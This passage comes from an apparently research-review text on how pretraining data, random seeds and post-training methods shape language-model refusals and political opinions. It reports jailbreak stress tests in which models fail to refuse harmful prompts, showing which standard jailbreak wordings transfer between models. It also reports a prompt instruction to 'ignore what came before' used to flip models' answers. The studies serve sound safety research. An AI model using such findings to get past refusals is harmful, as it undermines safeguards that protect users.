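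The effect of pretraining text can be hard to predict from its content. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. It chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before SFT and DPO (51% against 45%), but less often afterwards. They suggest that later training may target the behaviour more easily when pretraining has included more text about it.

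In one of the charter experiments, the starting model mattered only for clauses that fine-tuning left out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air only on examples that followed the charter and involved five of its seven clauses. The model learned those five perfectly with or without the charter documents. On the other two, it followed the charter 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them.

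Later training can also weaken the starting model's influence without containing any evidence about the behaviour being studied. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, lost refusals while learning arithmetic. Baines and colleagues also saw this influence weaken when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on assignments that still didn't distinguish the two motives. In a Gemma model that answered without first reasoning in writing, supervised fine-tuning left the charter-trained version 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control. With reinforcement learning instead, the difference was 8 points, and both versions mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the most profitable crew.

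## Chance differences between training runs

Most studies that varied the pretraining text trained only one model on each kind of text, so a difference between two models could come from the text or from chance in training. Lu and colleagues, for instance, repeated the later stages with three seeds, but all six of their branches started from the same partly trained model. Researchers have to pretrain several times on the same data to find out how much chance contributes.

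### What a seed fixes

Training uses random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. In pretraining, the seed usually determines the initial weights and the order in which the model reads the text. SFT and DPO start from existing weights, so their seed may determine only the order of the examples. Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors round as they add and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of the total.

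A nested design separates chance in pretraining from chance in later training. Researchers pretrain several models on each dataset and then put each of these base models through post-training (here SFT and DPO) several times. We can write a model's score as

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+a_i+b_{ij}+c_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all models, $a_i$ is the effect of dataset $i$, $b_{ij}$ is the effect of pretraining run $j$ on that dataset, and $c_{ijk}$ is the effect of post-training run $k$. Two models built on the same base model have the same $a$ and $b$, so only $c$ can make them differ. Two models from different pretraining runs on the same data differ in $b$ as well. With one pretraining run per dataset, $a$ and $b$ always change together, and no analysis can separate them.

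### Which prompts a model refuses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used this design to study refusals. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, which differ in the source, filtering and mixture of their text. For each recipe, they took three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds. They then post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, with different seeds, to get 150 models. Every run used the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO.

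Each model then wrote 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. An automatic judge labelled the responses, giving each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated how strongly these rates correlate across prompts. A high correlation means the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, even if one fails more often overall. The last column below shows the share of one model's most frequent failures, meaning prompts it fails to refuse at least 90% of the time, that the other model also fails to refuse at least that often.

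| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Shared near-certain failures |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes.

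These correlations give a rough breakdown of the variation between prompts. If each model's rates are a sum of independent parts, and all models' rates have the same variance across prompts, then the correlation between two models is the share of that variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Under these assumptions, about 78% of the variance is common to all 150 models, 3% is associated with the data recipe, 17% with the particular pretraining run and 2% with the post-training seed. So the models mostly fail on the same prompts, and the differences between them depend far more on the pretraining run than on the data recipe.

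The differences between runs are still large enough to matter for safety testing. Many of the prompts combine a harmful request with one of 91 standard wordings. The wording that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Models from the same pretraining run also share a distinctive pattern of non-refusal rates. By comparing these rates, Chang and colleagues matched models to their pretraining runs in all 75 cases, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. They matched models from unfamiliar runs to their data recipes in only 24 of 50 cases.

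### Correcting for noise in the measurements

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a non-refusal rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the measured correlation $r$ by a term for the noise in each model's rates:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

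Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. A reliability is the expected correlation between rates from two separate sets of 20 responses by the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split a model's 20 responses into two halves and compute the correlation $h$ between the halves' rates. The reliability for all 20 responses is then $2h/(1+h)$, so $h = 0.90$ gives 0.947.

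For twelve models with the same data recipe, the reliabilities were between 0.935 and 0.953. The uncorrected correlations averaged 0.930 for models with the same base model and 0.767 for models from different pretraining runs. Dividing these averages by about 0.945 to correct for imperfect reliability gives 0.984 and 0.812. The gap was already present before the correction. Chang and colleagues also repeated the post-training of all twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work. Each model and its repeat had a corrected correlation of almost exactly 1.

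Errors by the automatic judge are a more serious concern, because it labelled many refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowers that estimate to 27.8%. Two models with the same base model write very similar responses, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both and inflate their correlation. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. With their labels, and without the noise correction, the gap in correlation between models that share a base model and models that share only data was 0.156. The judge's labels for the same responses gave a gap of 0.203. The 95% interval for the gap based on human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

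The gap also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and after the researchers replaced the safety examples in SFT with others. But all the models came from the DataDecide family, and none had more than 1 billion parameters.

### The same seed does not give the same model

Chang and colleagues next tested whether sharing a seed is enough to make models fail on the same prompts, or whether they must share a trained base model. They pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and text order. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models with the same base model. On harmless prompts, the runs with the same seed were no more alike than other runs.

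The rounding differences make the runs diverge. In a short test with identical starting weights, nearly every block of weights differed slightly after one training step. By the end of a full run, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

The researchers also trained two more runs on the same data, one sharing only the original's initial weights and the other only its data order. Neither was detectably more like the original than a run that shared only the data. If a developer lost a base model, retraining from the recorded seed would therefore not restore its pattern of refusals unless the hardware and software also repeated every calculation exactly. These reruns all copy a single base model, so the small advantage of a shared seed may be larger or smaller for other base models.

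### How often a model refuses

The pretraining data had a bigger effect on how often models refused. The correlations don't reflect this, because two models correlate perfectly even if one fails 10 percentage points more often on every prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore also split the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, attributing 49% to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide (12 to 70% for the data recipe and 16 to 59% for the pretraining run), so it isn't certain that data matter more than chance in pretraining, even for average refusal rates.

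Comparing two data recipes with one model each is therefore risky. When Chang and colleagues compared every pair of recipes this way, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order found with all six models of each recipe.

### What pretraining runs learn differently

All these models received the same later training, yet its effect depended on the pretraining run. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied how this can happen, using an artificial world small enough that they could pretrain 278 models. The task is geometric and doesn't involve values or refusals.

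The models were trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to form something like an internal map to predict the statements well. The 278 runs differed only in their initial weights and data order, and their final losses (the errors in predicting the text) were within 5% of each other.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the median model's answers were within 10 degrees 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss was a poor way to find those 15, since only two were among the 27 models with the lowest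 loss.

Fine-tuning seeds mattered much less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each, the good models stayed good, the bad ones stayed bad, and only borderline ones varied much. They also took ten runs and combined each one's initial weights with each one's data order. A run's score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' reruns, in which sharing either the initial weights or the data order made no detectable difference.

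To test whether the internal map was responsible, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates inside the network, and the score on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. Giving each city another city's coordinates produced no improvement, so the gain came from correct geometry and not just from each city having a fixed label.

They then transferred a good model's map to two poor ones. They continued pretraining the poor models on ordinary text while pushing their internal activations towards the good model's, and kept pushing them during fine-tuning. The poor models' scores rose to 28% and 27%. As a control, they pushed the poor models towards their own earlier activations. This didn't help, so limiting how far the activations move is not enough. Training the poor models to copy the good model's next-token probabilities made the outputs more alike, but the score on mixed examples stayed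 at 7%.

Two models can therefore have similar outputs and still respond differently to the same training, because the training's effect on untrained cases depends on how each model represents those cases internally. This makes it more plausible that Lu and colleagues' branches lost different amounts of refusal because their weights differed in ways the tests before DPO didn't reveal.

The transplants recovered only a small part of what the true coordinates gave, and Yang and Park could not identify which property makes a map good. They repeated the transplant in two small language models, using facts about invented people and questions that require combining two facts. The weakest of ten versions of the 160-million-parameter model rose from 22% to 40%, while the control that used its own activations reached 26%. Different internal features could plausibly also produce the differences in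 refusals, but these experiments don't test that.

### When later seeds matter more

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* that fine-tuning seeds mattered more than pretraining seeds for BERT. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. At the largest size, two models fine-tuned from the same copy disagreed on 8.6% of the examples, and models fine-tuned from different copies disagreed on only slightly more, 10.1%.

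For each example, they split the expected error into three terms. Let $c$ be 1 if a model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $P$ and $F$ be the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds:

$$\text{expected error}=\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{P,F}[c]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}_F[c]\big)+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\operatorname{Var}_F(c)\big]$$

The squared term is the error that remains after averaging over all seeds, the middle term is the variance from pretraining, and the last is the variance from fine-tuning. For the largest BERT, the three terms averaged 0.111, 0.007 and 0.043 over examples. Its fine-tuning variance was about six times as large as its pretraining variance, and in general the ratio was between two and eight.

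The middle term is easy to overestimate. An average over five fine-tuning runs still contains a fifth of the fine-tuning variance, which makes the pretrained copies look more different than they are. Zhong and colleagues subtracted this excess, which for the largest BERT would have added about 0.009 and more than doubled the estimate.

The disagreement with Chang and colleagues probably arises partly because the seeds changed different things and the researchers measured the results differently. Fine-tuning BERT for classification adds an output layer with random initial weights, whereas Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples. A single right-or-wrong answer can also flip when its probability moves from 49% to 51%, a change that would hardly affect an average over 20 responses.

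It also matters whether the later training teaches the behaviour directly. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of a smaller BERT. They kept each copy's weights fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Much as D'Amour and colleagues had done, they then measured how closely the models' gender associations for different jobs matched the share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining run. The averages for the 25 copies had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pretraining run made no difference. The classifiers were trained to resolve pronouns, but their training data didn't determine how far they should rely on stereotypes to do so. Because the copies' weights were fixed, this training could also do less than fine-tuning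 to even out the differences between them.

Sellam and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that pretraining matters more on unfamiliar examples. They also fine-tuned whole copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar examples, models fine-tuned from the same copy with different seeds disagreed 6.4% of the time, and models from different copies disagreed 9.9% of the time. On examples designed to defeat common shortcuts, the figures were 11.7% and 18.1%. A new pretraining run added more disagreement on the unfamiliar examples, but disagreement between fine-tuning seeds rose in the same proportion.

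The fine-tuning seed can also change how often a model refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets with five seeds each, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning always raised this share substantially, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests.

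Some of that 9-point spread comes from random sampling of the responses. With 440 requests, sampling alone would typically spread five scores by at most 5 points, but the 9-point spread was the widest among twenty combinations of model, dataset and training length. The effect of the seed itself is probably several points.

Chang and colleagues found that the post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in average rates but only about 2% of the variation between prompts. In a separate check on OLMo 2 1B, changing only the DPO seed moved the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak prompts by up to 5.7 points, while the corrected correlation across harmful prompts stayed above 0.98. The order of the examples in post-training therefore seems to affect how readily a model refuses more than which prompts it refuses.

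### Behaviour that every run shares

In the nested design, comparing seeds shows how much $b$ and $c$ vary, but not whether $\mu$ is what the developers wanted. If every run acquires the same bias, that bias is part of $\mu$ and produces no variance. The T5 reward models' bias toward lists seems to have been largely of this kind.

All of Chang and colleagues' models share 78% of the variation between prompts, which could have several causes. The safety examples may have taught the models to refuse some kinds of prompt and not others, in which case the data determined the shared pattern. The models also have the same architecture and training method, whose inductive bias may have filled gaps in the data the same way each time. And some prompts may be hard for any model to recognize as harmful. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the safety examples or the architecture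 and see which prompts the models then fail on, since training with more seeds would change neither.

A small study can also miss behaviour that appears in only a few runs. In Yang and Park's experiment, 5.4% of the models scored at least 30% on mixed examples. A study of ten runs would have a 57% chance of including none of these models, and its researchers might conclude that the data never lead to a useful map. A study would need 54 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

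van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found two unusual runs among 50 small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Both were at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training. A developer who trains a large model once may notice such a jump, but many of Yang and Park's poor runs gave no comparable warning.

Variance between runs can also overstate how much the training data leave open, because some of it may be noise from the test. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between runs on tests of gender bias, but attribute them to small or poorly written tests rather than real differences in bias. Repeating the test on the same model with new questions would help show how much of the variance is noise.

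### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much results vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures this chance variation by repeating the fine-tuning with only the random seed changed, and uses these reruns as the control condition. Results varied between reruns by about twice the usually reported error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

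For Chang and colleagues' average non-refusal rates, we can work out how best to spend a given number of runs. The rate of a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. Divided in the same proportions as the variance above, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.72 points between pretraining runs and 2.10 between post-training runs. With $P$ pretraining runs and $K$ post-training runs for each, the standard error of the average is

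$$\sqrt{\frac{2.72^2}{P}+\frac{2.10^2}{PK}}$$

Six finished models could then give quite different precision:

| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs for each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.4 |

Repeating post-training on a single base model can't bring the error below 2.72 points, however many times the researchers do it. Doing so is tempting because a post-training run took about 30 processor-hours, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run.

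An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two data recipes, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about four pretraining runs of each. A 5-point difference requires about nine. Five points is a typical difference between two of the 25 recipes, whose averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. DataDecide provides three runs per recipe, which is enough to detect only unusually large differences in refusals.

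Three seeds can be enough to detect an effect that is large compared with the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests briefly training 3-billion-parameter models on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. The three seeds gave average gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on standard tasks. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to 0.9 points, so a study with one seed could have reported benefit or harm.

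If the change comes after pretraining, researchers need fewer runs because they can compare each pretrained copy with and without it. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 copies on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. The stereotype correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards, so the ranges overlap. But the correlation fell within most copies, by 0.16 on average, and a fall that large would rarely occur by chance ($p=0.001$).

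They also pretrained another 25 models from scratch on the altered text, but could not pair these in the same way. The correlation was another 0.06 lower, but the evidence for a real difference was weak ($p=0.13$). Their statistical method repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples, because both are limited samples. Resampling only the seeds would have given $p=0.005$, which would have overstated the certainty because the test covers just 60 occupations.

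One model is enough to support a claim about that model, such as how often it refuses a given request, but a claim about the data or the training method needs several pretraining runs. Few researchers can afford these for larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 processor-hours for each run of a 7-billion-parameter model. With only one base model, researchers can still vary the post-training seed, but their conclusions then apply only to that base model. Lu and colleagues' experiment with Pythia, in which late safety text again protected refusals, is therefore more valuable than three more post-training seeds on OLMo would have been.

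## The training objective and the order of stages

Developers choose the training objective and the order of the stages, though they can't control chance differences between training runs. Two developers can train the same base model on the same mixture of opinions, one with SFT and the other with DPO, and get policies that answer differently. A question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, shows why.

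### How each objective treats a 60% majority

Let $q$ be the probability that the policy answers $a$, and let $p$ be the share of training examples that favour $a$, here 60%. Training changes the log-odds $z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. In a plain gradient step, the average change in $z$ is proportional to:

$$\text{SFT: } p-q\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\big[p-\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))\big]\qquad \text{GRPO: } (2p-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{m(1-m)}\big]$$

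Here $z_0$ is the log-odds in DPO's reference policy, and $m$ is the share of $a$ among the answers that GRPO samples for one prompt.

SFT trains the policy to imitate each example. Examples of $a$ raise $q$, examples of $b$ lower it, and the two effects balance when $q=p$. Therefore $q$ ends at 60% from any starting point.

DPO widens the margin between two fixed responses, measured relative to the reference policy. Its average gradient is zero when $z-z_0=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $z$ and $z_0$ are the log-odds of the first response over the second under the trained and reference policies, and $p$ is the fraction of the data that prefers the first. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a 60% majority in the data moves the log-odds to 4.05, which gives the majority response a 98% probability over the other. If the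 data are evenly split, the average gradient is zero at $z=z_0$, and the policy keeps its initial preference.

GRPO learns from the policy's own samples. Consider a case where the policy samples eight answers to a prompt, each $a$ or $b$, and GRPO rewards those that match a target, which is $a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $b$. GRPO then subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Changing the target from $a$ to $b$ exactly reverses the update, so on average the updates push the policy towards the more common target. Without a KL penalty, this push continues whether the policy gives that answer 60% or 98% of the time. The size of the push is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the share of the eight answers that are $a$, so it shrinks as the answers become more uniform. If all eight agree, they get equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if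 all eight are wrong.

This matters most when the policy already prefers $a$ and all the new data favour $b$. The table gives each method's initial push towards $b$, relative to its push on an undecided policy:

| Starting probability of $a$ | Chance that eight samples agree | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 43% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 92% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.06 |
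| 99.9% | 99% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.006 |

DPO's pairs contain $b$ whether or not the policy would write it, so its initial push doesn't weaken when $b$ is unlikely, whereas GRPO can only reward $b$ after the policy has produced it. Practical optimizers rescale gradients, so these ratios are a rough guide to real training.

### Survey opinions in eleven mixtures

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Yang Liu and colleagues, compares the three methods using questions from Pew surveys of Americans. Liu and colleagues chose questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

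They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and left out the other half. The covered questions therefore test opinions the model has seen in other words, and the uncovered ones test whether a preference extends to questions it wasn't trained on.

For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in each order. SFT always came first because the base models picked the first option on about 95% of questions or more, regardless of its content. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage taught a preference.

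The agreement score counts the answers that match each group's most common answer:

$$\mathrm{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than the training mixture is, in the same direction. For example, after SFT on examples that were 60% Democratic, the Llama model had an agreement score of 0.72, or about 72 Democratic answers for every 28 Republican ones. Its amplification score was 0.12 out of a possible 0.40.

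### Which paths exaggerate the majority

The amplification scores below are in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25.

| Path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

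Nearly every combination exaggerated the majority on questions the training data covered, while answers to other questions usually leaned less than the data did. Those answers still moved towards the majority as its share grew, mostly between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. Training a model on one set of political questions therefore made it more partisan on others too, though to a lesser degree.

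Part of the exaggeration arises because the score counts only the model's most probable option, so a policy that answers $a$ with a probability of 60% counts as answering $a$ every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five paths, most for SFT, but did not disappear on average. They warn that the ranking of the paths can change with the score.

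DPO makes answer probabilities more extreme. After training on a balanced mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 for SFT and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO, on a scale where 0 means all options are equally probable and 1 means certainty. The mixture may not be balanced for each question, because 25 wordings can't be split evenly between two groups. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's exact solution turns a 13-to-12 split into a probability of 69% for the majority answer, and a 15-to-10 split into 98%. If the two groups' answers were spread over the wordings by chance, these uneven splits could explain much of the confidence.

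The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered. Average amplification was 4.4 points with GRPO last and 12.9 with DPO last. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a confident policy whose samples often agree, so a later GRPO stage has little to learn from, which fits the table of pushes. The low figure for GRPO last would then reflect weak learning rather than a fair balance of opinions. Qwen was an exception on the education questions, with amplification of −5.7 points when DPO came last and 2.2 when GRPO did.

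Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths on the party questions with three seeds. Every seed showed amplification, so chance doesn't explain the overall pattern, but a difference of a few points between two paths on one model could easily be noise. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 for OLMo after SFT and DPO to 0.076 for OLMo after SFT, GRPO and DPO. For SFT followed by GRPO, it was 0.064 on both Qwen and OLMo but only 0.025 on Llama. The seeds changed only post-training, so the evidence that the result holds across pretraining runs comes from the three base models.

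Adding five times as many general-knowledge examples to SFT also did not eliminate the amplification. But it largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, and agreement scores stayed close to the training mixture.

### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can undo a preference. They used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama different starting preferences, with Democratic agreement scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. They then ran a final training stage on each copy with each of the eleven mixtures.

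A second round of SFT brought every copy back to 0.5 when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. A balanced DPO stage left the copies close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to 0.5. Both results follow from the stopping points above. SFT settles at the mixture in the new data, while DPO adds the new evidence to the reference policy's log-odds. With $\beta=0.1$, about 61% of the pairs must favour $b$ to bring a policy that starts with a 99% preference for $a$ back to 50%, and about 72% must favour $b$ if it starts at 99.99%.

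GRPO did about as well as DPO except from the most extreme starting points, where the model would rarely sample an opposing answer for GRPO to reward. Training with one method and then the other was less dependable. With GRPO last, no mixture restored balance for four of the eleven Llama copies, five of the Qwen copies and eight of the OLMo copies. With DPO last, no mixture restored balance for three Llama copies and seven Qwen copies, but every OLMo copy had a mixture that did.

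The three-stage models had more training in the preference than the two-stage models before anyone tried to remove it, because their middle stage used the same one-sided mixture as the first. Some of their extra resistance may come from that additional training rather than from combining DPO with GRPO.

Low amplification therefore didn't come with easy correction. SFT followed by DPO and GRPO exaggerated the final mixture least but kept most of the earlier preference, as expected if the last stage changes little. SFT exaggerated more but was the easiest to reverse.

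### Equal scores with different histories

Liu and colleagues tested whether models with similar agreement scores but different training are equally easy to sway. They tried several interventions on 297 versions of Llama. One added a prompt instruction to ignore what came before and give the other party's answer. Another halved the weight change made by the last training stage, and a third fine-tuned the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers.

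The flip rate is the share of a model's answers for its preferred party that switch to the other party's answer. For models that went through three stages and ended up Democratic, the average flip rates were:

| Intervention | Democratic after the first stage | Neutral after the first stage | Republican after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to switch | 11% | 54% | 6% |
| Last change halved | 6% | 8% | 57% |
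| 40 opposing examples | 28% | 41% | 83% |

Models that began neutral were the easiest to sway through the prompt. Models that began Republican resisted the instruction but returned to Republican answers after a small change to their weights. Their high rate under halving is partly mechanical, since the last stage often reversed the first. The result for 40 new examples is more informative because those examples covered other questions, and it suggests that the earlier preference was still easy to recover. However, the gap was much smaller after two stages (26% for models that began Democratic and 37% for those that began Republican).

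The prompt results were less striking for models that ended up Republican. The instruction flipped 15% of answers in models that began neutral and 1% in those that began Republican. Qwen and OLMo showed the same broad patterns for prompts and weight changes. An agreement score alone therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to pressure or further training, much as equal refusal rates didn't predict how Lu and colleagues' models would respond to DPO.

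### Transfer to a student model

Developers often train a small student model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues picked pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three tasks: choosing what a word in a sentence refers to, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three kinds of student on the answers. None of the tasks required political or religious opinions.

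The students still leaned slightly towards their teachers' groups. On covered survey questions, the teachers in each pair differed in agreement score by an average of 63 points. Their students differed by 5.6 points for OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Each figure averages 45 pairs of students. If one student's score varies by about 4 points by chance, which is plausible given the seed results above, each average would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The transfer to the OLMo and Llama students would then be much larger than chance would explain, while the transfer to Qwen would be less certain.

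Some of the transfer might come from a habit of picking certain option numbers. On the word-reference task, which used the same numbered options as the survey, paired teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1. But transfer also appeared with lettered options and with free-form mathematics, so that habit can't be the whole cause.

### Values during ordinary post-training

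The survey experiment trains models on opinions directly, whereas most training data only touch on them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models express while learning from widely used datasets. They ran SFT on four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, using either WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions), and then applied three preference methods.

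The three methods were PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and aims for a fixed margin between them.

At regular points in training, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%. The study's main measure, drift, is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a stage.

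SFT changed the models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. With WildChat, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, many of them refusals by the chatbot, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive.

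Preference training on the public datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had less effect, and Bhatia and colleagues call that effect minimal. That description fits DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised support by 0.07 or less on the three topics they tabulate. It fits SimPO less well, because SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18.

They suspected that the pairs, and not the methods, were responsible for the small changes, because the preferred and rejected responses rarely differed in stance. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked either all the supportive or all the opposing responses as preferred. The table shows how far the preferred stance rose in the Llama model trained on WildChat:

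| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The low drift with ordinary data was therefore not a general limit of preference training. Most of DPO's gains came from neutral answers, although the new pairs contrasted support with opposition and were not meant to include neutral responses. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already expresses and only partly moves it towards others. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but on abortion DPO shifted the model almost equally far in both directions.

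PPO didn't always preserve the starting stance either. In a model first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. The paper reports the same drift figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so it's unclear which model they belong to.

Both studies find that SFT quickly moves a model towards the opinions in its data, that DPO can strongly shift the model's opinions when the two responses in a pair express different ones, and that the training method affects the result even when the opinions in the data are the same. Their reinforcement-learning results are harder to compare because Bhatia and colleagues used a reward model and a KL penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues rewarded the chosen survey answer directly and used no KL penalty.

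### When a preferred response becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where DPO makes a preferred response less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they study where the lost probability goes. They trained each of three models on a single prompt with one-word answers, which ruled out long responses and conflicts between examples as causes of the displacement.

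Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The damage was worst when the two answers were similar.

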